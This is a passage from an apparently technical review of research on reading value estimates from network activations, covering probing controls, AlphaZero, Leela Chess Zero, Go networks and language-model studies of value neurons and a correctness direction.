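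It is less clear why the policy network did worse than the value network. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) found that separate policy and value networks specialise in different information. In their example of an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line, the policy only has to separate parts to accept from parts to reject, while the value also depends on how many parts are left. But in their experiments with 16 video games, PPO's policy networks held 37% more information about value when they were separate than when they shared layers with the value network. Garcin and colleagues attribute this to the agents drifting towards situations where the screen itself carried more information about value, rather than to the policy networks being better at extracting it. The supervised Pong readouts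 may also have relied on information in the screen itself, by computing value from the positions of the ball and the paddles.

### Criticism of consistency-based search

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) found the same weakness in language models. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, they proved that a readout of any yes-or-no feature of the questions can reach the lowest possible value of Burns and colleagues' loss. For example, suppose the feature is whether the question contains the letter z. A readout that sets p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 when it does, and the reverse when it doesn't, makes both terms of the loss zero. The theorem shows only that such readouts exist. It doesn't show that a linear readout can express them or that training will find them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments.

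In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The readouts' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, and a substantial number of runs perfectly separated the prompts by the added word. In a more realistic version, the prompt mentioned what a character called Alice thought of the review, and the readouts predicted her opinion. The sentiment of the review was still visible in the activations, but it was less prominent. Principal component analysis, which picks the direction along which the data vary most, made similar predictions, so the consistency requirement apparently had little effect on the predictions.

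Later methods fixed some of these problems. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Hänni and others, 2024) tries to remove distracting features by clustering the activations and normalising each cluster separately. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) rewrites the search as a problem with an exact solution, so the result no longer depends on a random starting point. The new method is about as accurate as the original.

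*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) instead looks for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. To show the method's limits, the experimenters tested it on a made-up preference for poems that mention the sun. It did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem doesn't involve the sun. The method would have the same problem with an overseer whose definition of success is equally idiosyncratic.

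Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of such methods under less convenient conditions in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* and found none reliable. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, almost every method tracked the statements' political leaning instead. When 99% or more of the training examples were harmless computer commands, no unsupervised method detected malicious ones with an AUC above 0.75. A readout fitted with labels from a much easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers, detected them with an AUC of 0.87 on a large model but only 0.67 on a smaller one. This result modestly supports using the outcomes one has, even if they come from easier cases.

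The Pong authors' own plans also moved towards using outcomes. In the comments under their article they posted notes by Klassert on single-player games, where there is no opponent whose value should cancel. One would record a near-optimal policy and several noisier versions of it, fit a readout for each, and combine some of four terms:

- the squared TD error, including the true rewards;
- the squared difference between estimates and returns;
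- minus the variance of the estimates, so that they can't all be the same;
- (v(s) − vᵢ(s) − σᵢ(s)²)², where vᵢ is the value for noisy version i and σᵢ(s)² is a fitted gap that can't be negative.

The last term requires the original policy to be worth at least as much as each noisy version in every state. It uses no rewards, but it constrains the estimate only weakly. For example, a feature that encodes which side the ball is on would satisfy it if vᵢ were the same feature minus a constant.

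A commenter objected that using the true reward felt like "cheating", because the aim was to learn what the agent values. A readout fitted to real returns reflects what actually happens, which may differ from what the agent expected. The objection is fair if one wants to discover an unknown goal. But behaviour without rewards doesn't determine the value of any state, so the method needs another source of information. And an overseer who wants to know who is winning at chess cares about what actually happens.

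### Controls

A readout can score well for reasons largely unrelated to any value estimate inside the network. One check is to compare it with a readout from an untrained network, a baseline Karvonen used for player skill. An untrained network's activations still carry a scrambled version of its input, which a readout can often use.

Another check is to fit a readout to the network's input. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) studied a network that plays the board game Hex and treated the raw board as layer 0. If a readout does as well on the raw input as on later layers, the network's computations have added nothing the readout can use. In Pong, the equivalent input would be the screen, or the positions and speeds of the ball and paddles.

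The result of this check depends on how capable the reader of the input is. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a readout predicted from the first 48 tokens of an answer whether the answer would be correct, with an AUC of 0.758. Simple features of the visible text gave only 0.515, but a second language model trained to judge the same text reached 0.770. The test had only 45 wrong answers, so the readout and the second model are effectively tied. An overseer could therefore have had the same warning without access to the activations. The first model may still have an estimate of its chances, since the second model may have learned to compute its own.

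Shuffling the labels shows whether the fitting procedure can produce a good score when the labels carry no information. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026), which fits readouts for a text's time horizon, reports that readouts with shuffled labels or along random directions performed at chance. For value, the researcher should shuffle results between whole games, so that all the positions in a game still share one label. If the readout then beats chance on the test set, it must be recognising individual games. Lovering and colleagues used a related control that keeps the labels but rearranges the cells of the Hex board, in the same way for every board. The scrambled boards contain the same information, but their patterns mean nothing in Hex, so the drop in accuracy measures how much the readout depends on what the network has learned about the game.

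The test set should consist of new situations, so the data should be split by whole game or whole question. A random split of positions could put move 30 of a game in the fitting set and move 31 in the test set with the same result attached. Even with the right split, a readout that detects only difficulty would score well. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question reveals the problem, because the AUC of such a readout falls from 0.90 to 0.5. *Operational Proto-Introspection* includes such a comparison, and some signal remains.

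Finally, the estimates need to match actual returns. The supervised Pong readouts used the value head's outputs as labels, so even a perfect match would have reproduced that head's errors. Averages over repeated completions, like those Chen and colleagues used, are a better reference. In chess, positions that the readout values at 0.7 should lead to an average score of about 0.7. One can also test the estimate by changing a situation by hand. A reader of the Pong article suggested moving the paddle so that it misses the ball by increasing distances, to see whether the estimate behaves like an expected reward.

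Canavan and colleagues warn that in cases where nobody knows the outcomes, an unsupervised method may fail unnoticed until the failure is catastrophic. A supervised readout is also untested in those cases, but the overseer can at least start from its error rate where returns are known.

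## Value and related concepts in chess and Go networks

Chess and Go are well suited to studying value inside a network because every finished game has a result and a strong engine can estimate who is ahead in any position. The meaning of a successful readout depends on how the network was trained. A network trained partly to predict who wins was almost certain to develop an estimate of who is winning. Only a readout from a network trained on moves alone can show that such an estimate arises as a by-product.

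| Network | What it learned to predict | Did training include value? |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (chess) | Moves preferred by its own search, and game results | Yes |
| Leela Chess Zero | Moves preferred by its own search, and game results | Yes |
| ELF OpenGo (Go) | Moves preferred by its own search, and game results | Yes |
| Searchless chess, value versions | Stockfish's estimates of who is winning | Yes |
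| Searchless chess, imitation version | Stockfish's best move | No |
| Karvonen's chess models | The next character of human games | No |
| Imitation-trained Go network | The next move in recorded games | No |

The most thorough work is on networks whose training included predicting value. It is still useful here because it shows how well a readout works when the network certainly represents value.

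### AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. Its network has 20 shared layers that feed a policy head and a value head, and a search procedure uses both to explore possible continuations. Training pushes the policy head towards the moves that the search explored most, and the value head towards the results of the games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues searched the shared layers for concepts that human players use.

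"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" defines a concept as any function that turns a position into a number. The researchers took many concepts from Stockfish 8, an older version of the engine that uses hand-written rules to score material, mobility, king safety and threats and combines the scores into a total. They wrote another 116, including forks and pins. They then fitted a linear readout for each concept, at every layer and at many stages of training, on up to 100,000 positions from human games. Because each layer has 16,384 activations, they penalised the sum of the absolute weights, which leaves most weights at zero.

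They measured the fit with

r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

which is 1 for a perfect readout and 0 for one that always guesses the average. For Stockfish's total score, r² passed 0.75 after ten layers, in networks that had trained for at least 64,000 of the million steps. A readout with an r² of 0.75 has a typical error half as large as the spread of the scores themselves. Before about 16,000 steps the score was hardly readable at all, so the readout depends on something that AlphaZero learned and not just on the layout of the board.

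Stockfish's total score, though, is calculated from the position as it stands, without looking ahead, and is not a chance of winning. The readout's largest errors reflect this. Among the most extreme were 12 positions that the readout scored as better for White than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. If Black has just taken White's queen and White is about to take Black's in return, a count of the pieces puts White a queen down, although the trade is nearly even. McGrath and colleagues point out that Stockfish searches deeper during exchanges, so its scoring rules can ignore a capture that is about to happen. AlphaZero's network has to account for the capture because AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through the exchange. The readout was therefore probably closer to the truth than its label in these positions, but r² alone would not show this.

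McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict the value head's output from human concepts. When they used only the differences in piece counts, the weights settled close to the piece values that beginners learn. When they used broader concepts, material began to matter at about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility at about 32,000. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author, compared games between versions of the network before he had seen the regression results, and his observations fit them well. He noticed that the 16,000-step version misjudged material, and that the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in king safety.

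None of this establishes that AlphaZero uses the quantities the readouts recover. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that the usual check, changing one concept while holding the rest fixed, is often impossible in chess. For example, if a queen is pinned against its king, removing the threat to the queen also changes whether the king is in check.

### Value labels against move labels

A network trained on moves might estimate who is winning less accurately than one trained on evaluations. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of training on the same chess positions. They took 10 million human games and used Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning in every position and after every legal move. A fixed formula converts the engine's score into a percentage, so a one-pawn advantage becomes 59% and a nine-pawn advantage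 becomes 96%.

Ruoss and colleagues then trained networks of the same design on different labels. One version predicts state values and plays the move that leaves the opponent with the lowest value. Another predicts action values and plays the move with the highest value. A third, the imitation version, predicts only Stockfish's top-ranked move. None of them searches through continuations, which is why people call this work searchless chess. The table shows results for small versions with 9 million parameters. Elo ratings are relative to the imitation version, which is set to zero. A lead of 264 Elo points corresponds to an expected score of about 82%.

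| Trained to predict | Puzzles solved | Elo, same number of games | Elo, same number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action values | 83.3% | +492 | +252 |
| State values | 77.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Best move | 65.7% | 0 | 0 |

The first two columns of results unfairly favor the action-value version, because each position supplies about 30 action values but only one state value and one best move. When each version trained on 40 million labels, the two value versions were about equally strong, and the imitation version was still much weaker.

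Ruoss and colleagues suspect that the best move carries less information because it doesn't reveal whether the second-best move is almost as good or loses at once. This agrees with the earlier point that an agent's choices reveal more about its action values when those choices vary. They expect that training on a full distribution over moves would close most of the gap, but they did not test this. Human games come closer to providing such a distribution, since different people play different moves in the same position. Maia, a project that learned from 12 million human games to predict moves at different levels of play, used labels of this kind.

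The value versions also use more computation per move, because they run the network once for every legal move, while the imitation version runs it only once. Evaluating every legal move also helps within a single network. AlphaZero solves 56.1% of puzzles when it plays the move its policy head ranks highest, and 82.0% when it tries each legal move and plays the one its value head rates highest. For Leela Chess Zero, the figures are 88.6% and 95.9%. Some of the imitation version's deficit may therefore come from choosing a move without evaluating the resulting positions, rather than from having less information about who is winning.

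Playing strength is only indirect evidence of what a network represents. Ruoss and colleagues' imitation network could contain a good value estimate that its choice of move doesn't fully use. They didn't test for one by fitting readouts to the network's activations, but their data would suit such a test well because every position has a value label.

The largest action-value network, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2895 against humans in fast online games, which is grandmaster level. A network can evidently estimate chess values very accurately without explicit search. Even so, some of its failures would matter to anyone who used such an estimate as a reward or a warning:

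- All forced wins have the same label, 100%, so the network had no reason to prefer a checkmate in three moves to one in five. It sometimes wandered about in winning positions until it drew or lost. Ruoss and colleagues dealt with this by letting Stockfish choose whenever the top five moves all scored above 99%.
- The network sees only the current position. A game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, so the true value can depend on moves that the network has no record of.
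- In one game the network strongly favoured giving up a rook for a knight and rated its own side as better. One move later it had reversed its opinion and agreed with Stockfish, which had rated the other side as better all along.

The last of these would produce a large TD error, even though nothing unexpected had happened on the board. An overseer alerted at that point would learn that the earlier estimate was wrong, but one move too late to prevent the sacrifice.

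### Networks that learned from moves alone

Karvonen trained models on the text of human games, given as strings of characters with no results, evaluations or picture of the board. To test whether the models represent where the pieces are, Karvonen fitted a separate linear readout for each of the 64 squares. Each readout sorts its square into one of 13 classes, which are empty or one of six kinds of piece in either colour. On 10,000 new games, the best readouts for the larger model classified 99.6% of squares correctly, or about one error in every four positions. Readouts from an untrained network classified 74.7% correctly, largely because so many squares are empty or easy to guess.

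Karvonen also checked that the model uses this board. In each of 5,000 positions, he picked a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted the readout's direction for that piece on that square from the activations. The text of the game stayed the same. If the model relies on its internal board, it should then play as though the piece were gone. After the edit, 92.0% of its moves were legal on a board without the piece. Without the edit, only 40.5% were, mostly because the model kept trying to move that piece.

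This is better evidence than any available for AlphaZero's concepts, because it shows that the network represents a quantity it wasn't trained to output, and that this quantity affects its moves. The same models also represent player skill, as described earlier, but that result calls for some caution. Karvonen's readout of White's actual rating was off by 150 points on average, compared with 215 for an untrained network. Most of the players had similar ratings, so even a poor readout couldn't be very far off.

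Board and skill are both ingredients of value, but neither of them is an estimate of who is winning.

The evidence from Go covers a wider range of concepts. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) collected about 10,000 games that volunteer reviewers had commented on for the players. They ran the positions through two networks. One was trained to imitate the moves in 228,000 recorded games and played at the level of a strong amateur. The other was ELF OpenGo, which learned from self-play and is far stronger. At each layer, they fitted linear readouts for patterns that simple rules can detect on the board, such as a wall of four stones in a row, and for the technical terms that reviewers used in their comments.

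The two networks gave nearly the same results. For board patterns, the average AUC was 0.96 in the imitation network and 0.98 in ELF OpenGo, and for the reviewers' terms it was 0.68 and 0.70. Across individual words, the two networks' scores correlated at 0.97. Patterns were easiest to read from early layers and the reviewers' terms from later ones. The terms were also significantly easier to read from the imitation network than from an untrained copy of it.

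Much of the correlation between the two networks' scores probably comes from the words, so it is weak evidence that imitation teaches a network almost everything that self-play does, including how to judge who is winning. "Pincer" has an AUC of 0.91 in both networks because it names a recognisable corner pattern. "Force" has 0.58 in both, partly because people also use it in its everyday sense. Reviewers also mention things that didn't happen in the game and leave out things that both players can see, which limits every readout in the same way. The two networks differ so much in strength that they are unlikely to have learned nearly the same things about Go. The scores barely reflect whatever makes ELF OpenGo better, which could well include a more accurate judgement of who is winning.

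None of the terms refers to winning or losing. The closest is "point", which can mean the score or a place on the board. Its AUC was 0.59 in the imitation network and 0.61 in ELF OpenGo.

### The missing test

None of these studies takes a network trained only on moves and fits a readout for who is winning. Gillin's readout of material balance and a Go player's description of a territory-like feature inside a move predictor come close. We can therefore argue only by analogy that pure move predictors represent value. They represent other useful things that nobody trained them to represent, and value would be useful too.

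The test would be simple, but it would need more careful baselines than the tests for board and skill. Material balance is a weighted sum of the pieces on the board. If a network represents every piece linearly, a linear readout can compute that sum, counting a queen as nine pawns, and predict results fairly well even if the network represents only the position and not its value. So the researcher should also fit a linear readout that predicts results from the true board position, and measure how much the activations improve on it. A second baseline should use the two players' ratings, since the network's estimate of skill also predicts results.

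Another difficulty is that a chess network might store its estimate of who is winning relative to the player whose turn it is. The direction that means "White is winning" on White's turns would then mean "Black is winning" on Black's, and a single readout fitted to all positions with the label "White won" could find nothing, because the two halves of the data would cancel out. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that a network trained on the board game Othello stores discs in this relative way, as "mine" or "yours" rather than black or white. Following this finding, Karvonen fitted separate readouts for White's and Black's turns.

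The timing of a readout also matters, because a move takes several characters or tokens to write and the board changes only when the move is complete. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) therefore fits its board readouts only at the last token of each move. It uses fixed colours, so researchers still differ on whether to use the relative encoding.

If a readout passed all these checks and predicted results better than the board and the ratings do, Karvonen's editing method could show whether the network uses that information. Real players behave differently when they are losing, so if the network does use it, pushing the activations towards "losing" should make the predicted moves more desperate without changing where the network represents the pieces.

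### Look-ahead in a single pass

A network could estimate a position's value from general features such as material and king safety, or by looking ahead at future moves. The difference matters in sharp positions, where a player who seems to be losing may have a forced win. The clearest evidence that networks can look ahead comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on AlphaZero's design. Its network has 15 layers and about 100 million parameters, and keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares.

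Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, switched off Leela's search and studied the moves that its policy head chooses in a single pass. They started with 900,000 chess puzzles, each with one winning move. They removed the puzzles that Leela got wrong, and also those that a weaker version of the network could solve, because these probably don't require looking ahead. That left about 22,500 puzzles.

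In one of these puzzles, White plays a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If Leela computes this sequence in advance, its activations should contain information about h4 before it selects the knight move. To test this, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to the position that spoils the combination but hardly affects the weaker network. They ran Leela on both positions and copied the activations for one square at one layer from the changed position into the run on the original. If the correct move then becomes much less likely, the original activations for that square held information that Leela's choice of move depends on.

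In the early layers, the important square was the changed one. In the middle layers it was h4, the square of the future rook move, and in the late layers it was g6, where the knight lands. Averaged over all the puzzles, copying the activations for the future move's square at layer 10 lowered the log-odds enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The most important of the other squares had less than a third of that effect.

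Jenner and colleagues also found part of the look-ahead mechanism. These networks pass information between squares through components called attention heads. One head in layer 12 often carries information from the square of the future move back to the square of the immediate one. Setting that one connection, out of roughly 1.5 million, to zero lowered a 50% probability to 18% or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles. *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* (Cruz, 2025) later identified more heads involved in look-ahead.

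Finally, a readout could predict the player's move after next, such as the rook move in the example, with 92% accuracy. This readout multiplies activations from pairs of squares, so it is not linear. The researchers already knew the correct first move, and the readout starts from the square where that move lands.

These results are for puzzles that Leela solves, and Jenner and colleagues don't claim that it looks ahead in every position. The effects were also weaker in puzzles where the opponent's reply doesn't land on the same square as the first move, so some of the mechanism may be specialised for sacrifices. Leela was trained on both game results and search outcomes, which rewards looking ahead more than training to predict human moves does.

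### Solutions that later layers override

Leela can also compute a winning line and then not play it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* traces how Leela's choice of move develops from layer to layer. The paper switches off the contributions of all layers after a given point and passes what is left to the policy head, which outputs the moves the network would have played if it had ended there. In many puzzles, the winning move ranked first at a middle layer but not at the final one. The paper collects 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles".

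Nearly half of the puzzles end in checkmate, and 87.3% involve a sacrifice. In about two thirds of them, Leela replaces the winning move with a quiet one, neither a check nor a capture. Most of the winning moves are lost at the very end, since the network still solves 63.4% of the puzzles just before its last computation.

With more than a dozen layers to choose from, one could often hit on the right move by luck, so the study repeated Jenner and colleagues' experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The square of the future move was important again, and cutting the same connection again made the winning move less likely. A readout for the future move was right up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% for puzzles that Leela solves. The network had evidently worked out the combination in many of the forgotten puzzles, though luck may account for some of them.

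The researchers propose that the network learned to prefer safe moves, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these. To test this, they steered the activations at layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, far more than steering in random directions did. It also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved, so it did more than release suppressed solutions. However, puzzles are designed to reward aggression, and a more reckless player would do better on them for that reason alone.

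In 97.0% of the same puzzles, Leela's value head gives a higher chance of winning to the position after the correct move than to the position after the move its policy ranks highest. This is the most relevant result for an overseer, because it means the value output usually identifies the better move when the policy output does not, if it is run on both resulting positions.

Its estimate of the current position can still be badly wrong. An earlier section described a forced win that the value head rated at 1.4%, and left open whether the head had misjudged it or had allowed for a player who would miss the winning move. Another puzzle in the study helps to settle this. White can force checkmate by sacrificing the queen. The policy head gives the sacrifice a probability of 28.7%, and gives 63.7% to a different capture. The value head rates White's chance of winning at 100% after the sacrifice,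 0.3% after the other capture and practically zero after everything else. A player who followed these probabilities should therefore win about

0.287 × 1.00 + 0.637 × 0.003 ≈ 0.29

of the time. The value head's estimate for the current position is 0.123. In a third puzzle, with a rook sacrifice, the same calculation gives 0.12 and the value head's estimate is 0.045.

The value head's estimate is therefore too low even for a player who usually misses the win. It is much too low for a player who uses search, as Leela does in the games the value head was trained on. When the researchers ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move, so the true value for such a player should be close to 1. The researchers selected these unusually difficult positions because the policy head fails on them, so the results don't show how often the value head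 is wrong in ordinary games. They show that an explicitly trained value estimate can indicate a loss in a position that the network would win with search.

In chess, the overseer can remedy this with fairly little compute by evaluating the position after each legal move, then taking the best value for the player or averaging the values, weighted by how likely the player is to choose each move. By the Bellman equation, the result should match the direct estimate for the current position, so a mismatch is a warning that the overseer can detect without outcome labels.

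### Which layer to read

Despite these overrides, the later layers usually correct mistakes. A policy taken from layer 10 has a rating of about 1080, one taken from the layer before last has about 1670, and the full network has about 2270. Reading value from a middle layer, before a late preference for safety can interfere, could work in a forgotten puzzle, but the overseer wouldn't know which positions are forgotten puzzles. Disagreement between layers is not a useful warning sign either, because the middle layers' ranking of moves has almost no correlation with the final ranking in typical positions.

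The best layer for a readout depends on the quantity being read. In AlphaZero, Stockfish's total score was readable from the tenth layer on, while threats and some measures of material were most readable in early layers and less so later. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network either uses this information and discards it, or stores it in a form that a linear readout can't recover. In Karvonen's larger model, the board was most readable at layer 12 of 16, but player skill was most readable at the last layer. A researcher looking for value should therefore fit a readout at every layer and choose the one that works best on games with known results.

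Even then, a linear readout may underestimate what a layer contains. In Leela's middle layers, the information that decides a puzzle is stored on whichever square the future move will land on. A linear readout has fixed weights for each square, so it can't switch from reading h4 in one position to reading b7 in the next. McGrath and colleagues describe a similar problem with their sparse readouts, which might learn to detect an attack on the queen only on the squares where queens most often stand. Leela's own value head uses non-linear layers. It compresses each square's activations to 32 numbers, combines all the squares through another non-linear layer, and then outputs the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. If it takes that much processing to get a value from the last layer, a weighted sum of an earlier layer's activations will probably miss some of the information about value.

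The choice of layer also affects which player's result the estimate predicts. In the queen sacrifice puzzle, the position is worth 1 to a player who finds the winning move and about 0.29 to one who plays according to Leela's policy head. A middle layer may contain the winning line without any sign that later layers will reject it. A readout fitted to Stockfish's labels would tell an overseer whether the position is good. To warn that this network is about to miss the win, the readout needs to be fitted to the results of games that the policy head played by itself, and probably needs to use a layer late enough to include the mistake.

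## Value estimates inside language models

For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. When a problem has a checkable answer, Xu and colleagues reward only the finished answer, giving 1 if it is right and 0 if wrong. Without discounting, the value of an unfinished answer is therefore the chance that the model will answer correctly if it continues from there.

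Researchers can measure this chance by having the model finish the same text many times. If 12 of 20 completions are right, the value is about 0.6. If the model then writes another paragraph and only 4 of 20 completions from that point are right, the value has dropped to about 0.2. The TD error is −0.4, so the paragraph probably contains a mistake. This method takes a lot of compute and requires someone to know the right answer. Once fitted, a readout would avoid both problems.

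When a language model answers a question, a value estimate inside it would concern its own chances of success, whereas a chess network trained on human games predicts what other people will do. Developers first train a language model to predict text (pretraining), then usually train it further to follow instructions and earn rewards. Most research on value in language models uses models that have been through both stages, so finding a value estimate in one of them doesn't show that pretraining alone produced it.

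Xu and colleagues suggest that a capable policy may implicitly contain information about value, because the formula for a soft-optimal policy links the two. But the same policy is consistent with any choice of the value function V. They present the argument as motivation, not proof, so the evidence for value estimates comes from experiments.

### Predicting success from the question

The easiest value to test is that of the first state, before the model has written anything. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) trained a linear readout on the activations at the last token of a programming task to predict whether the model's first attempt would pass the task's tests. On new tasks the readout had an average AUC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 when prompt length was used as the predictor. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues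 (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, did much the same with trivia questions, for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their readouts also worked on other collections of factual questions and predicted success better than the models' stated confidence.

A readout taken before the model starts answering mostly detects how hard the question is. This is consistent with estimating value, since the value of the first state is the question's difficulty for that particular model. But many of the same questions are also hard for other models, so the information may not be specific to the model being read.

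*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether readouts fitted to a model's own activations predict its success better than readouts fitted to a different model's activations on the same questions. The study used three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In maths, the other model's activations worked just as well. On factual questions, they worked about as well for two of the three models.

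The models either both succeeded or both failed on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the maths problems, so a readout of one model's chances was bound to predict the other's fairly well. Ashuach and colleagues therefore also ran the comparison on just the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Each model's own activations then had a small but consistent advantage of about 5% on factual questions. The advantage grew in later layers, as expected if it came from looking up a fact in memory. There was still no advantage in maths.

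This suggests that an overseer could use a trusted model to estimate another model's chances of success from the question alone, without access to that model's activations. But it also counts against the idea that a language model contains a private estimate of its chances in maths, at least before it starts to write.

Even the model's internal signal about facts may not track truth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) found that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something. When it recalls a false association, its activations largely overlap with those for correct answers, and standard detectors fail. Other made-up answers produce different activations and are easy to catch. A readout would therefore miss cases where the model has learned something wrong, which people may also find hard to spot.

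### Recognising a right answer

Other readouts are used to check an answer that is already written. In *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) used activations at the tokens that state the exact answer to detect errors better than earlier methods did, but their readouts carried over only between tasks that require similar skills.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, used only 50 questions to compute a direction in a model's activations, by subtracting the average for wrong answers from the average for right answers. They then chose the option that scored highest along that direction. On a school science test, one small model's accuracy rose to 61.1%, from 41.0% when they chose the option the model assigned the highest probability. When they instead subtracted the activations for a question with no answer from those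 for right answers, accuracy fell to 35.1%, because the direction mostly detected the presence of an answer.

They also compared the directions for school science, biology and questions that invite popular misconceptions. In two of three models these were almost at right angles, which would explain why readouts of correctness transfer so poorly between tasks. The paper's larger claim, that activations contain much more about correctness than outputs do, needs caution because the paper has also appeared under the title *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*.

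A model's activations can also identify a right answer that the model is unlikely to produce. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* describes work in which a model's activations ranked the correct answer highest although the model systematically failed to give it. A readout of those activations would identify the correct answer, but the value of the question under the model's own policy would be close to zero.

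### Value neurons

The readout that Xu and colleagues trained with TD errors takes all of a layer's activations as input. To find out how many it needed, they ranked the inputs by the total size of the weights attached to each one and removed the lowest-ranked first. The AUC for predicting success from the question hardly changed even when less than 1% of the inputs were left. Xu and colleagues call these remaining inputs value neurons, where a neuron is one of the numbers that a layer passes on.

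Value neurons predict only moderately well. Across four models and two benchmarks, they had an average AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.60 for the linear readout from *No Answer Needed* and 0.52 for the models' stated confidence. Question length alone reached 0.62 and, for the smallest model, beat the value neurons on both benchmarks. The comparison also somewhat favours value neurons, because it uses the number of neurons that gave the best result. By the last token of the answer, the AUC was mostly above 0.8.

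Xu and colleagues also switched off value neurons in a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been through reinforcement learning on maths and solved 75.2% of the problems in the MATH500 benchmark. They set the top 1% of value neurons to zero in four early layers, one layer at a time. Accuracy fell to 20.3% on average, and to 1.2% for one layer. Zeroing randomly chosen neurons left accuracy at 74.6%.

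This shows that the model depends on these neurons, but not that it depends on them because they represent value. Xu and colleagues point out that the chosen neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activations, and zeroing those could break the model whatever they represent. They also zeroed neurons chosen with Wanda, a pruning method that takes activation size into account. This supports their explanation, since it also hurt the model somewhat, lowering accuracy to 65.8%.

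Two other results support their interpretation. Xu and colleagues trained a second readout of the same design to predict the next token, and zeroing its most important neurons did no harm. If the selection procedure simply picked neurons with large activations, zeroing these neurons should have done harm too. Zeroing value neurons in one layer also halved accuracy on MATH500 but barely changed it on two tests of factual recall. That could mean that the neurons are specific to reasoning towards a goal, or that a damaged model has more chances to go wrong in a long chain of reasoning than in a one-line answer. The researchers call the evidence preliminary and leave open whether readouts trained on different sets of answers would select the same neurons.

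### Dopamine neurons

Xu and colleagues also looked for neurons that track changes in value. In animals, dopamine neurons signal the difference between expected and received reward, which resembles a TD error. The researchers divided answers into paragraphs and estimated the value at the end of each by having the model finish the answer several times. They then trained a readout to predict the change in value over each paragraph, and again a small fraction of the neurons was enough.

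In the paper's examples, one such neuron peaks when the model finds a key step and dips when it makes a logical error, a signal that would be useful for monitoring. However, both training and evaluation used only paragraphs where the value changed by more than 0.3. A monitor would mostly process ordinary paragraphs, and the evaluation doesn't measure how often the readout would raise false alarms on them.

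The readout was useful for choosing between continuations, where false alarms matter less. The model wrote four versions of each next paragraph and kept the one with the highest readout score. Across three models, this solved 72.3% of the MATH500 problems, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random and 67.3% for asking the model how likely each version was to be right.

### The value axis

All of these readouts are trained on answers that someone has checked. Jiang and colleagues looked for a more general estimate of whether a model is on the right track, whatever its goal. They derived a value direction in Qwen3-8B, which they call the value axis, from a guessing game in which a player rewrites a series of paragraphs to satisfy a hidden criterion, such as including a dash. The user replies to each attempt with +1 or −1. After some wrong guesses, the player works out the criterion and satisfies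 it on the first attempt for each later paragraph. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, followed a plan to write 300 of these conversations, and Qwen3-8B only read them.

In the first paragraph after the discovery, Jiang and colleagues averaged Qwen's activations over the tokens after the dash and subtracted the average over the tokens before it. They then averaged these differences over all the conversations to get the value axis. On 25 new criteria, the axis separated tokens after the key word or symbol from tokens before it with an AUC above 0.95.

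This result is weaker than it looks. Tokens after the dash always come later in the paragraph, so a direction that tracked position could also do well. The player also already knows the criterion, so the user's approval is almost certain before the dash appears, and the expected reward should hardly change at that point. The axis may reflect whether the requirement has been met more than the chance of success.

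Better evidence comes from tasks that don't involve the game. Jiang and colleagues had Qwen solve 455 problems from AIME, an American maths competition, and then asked it whether each answer was correct. Scores on the value axis were higher when Qwen replied "yes" than when it replied "no". When they asked whether the answer was incorrect, scores were higher for "no", so the axis doesn't just detect agreement. Even before the reply, the score separated answers that Qwen usually called correct from the rest with an AUC above 0.75. Scores also dropped just before Qwen wrote something like "Wait" and changed its approach.

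Besides changing how often Qwen backtracked, steering the activations up made the model more likely to say that an unfinished answer would turn out right. On programming problems, steering up produced shorter programs with fewer comments, while steering down produced long, rambling explanations.

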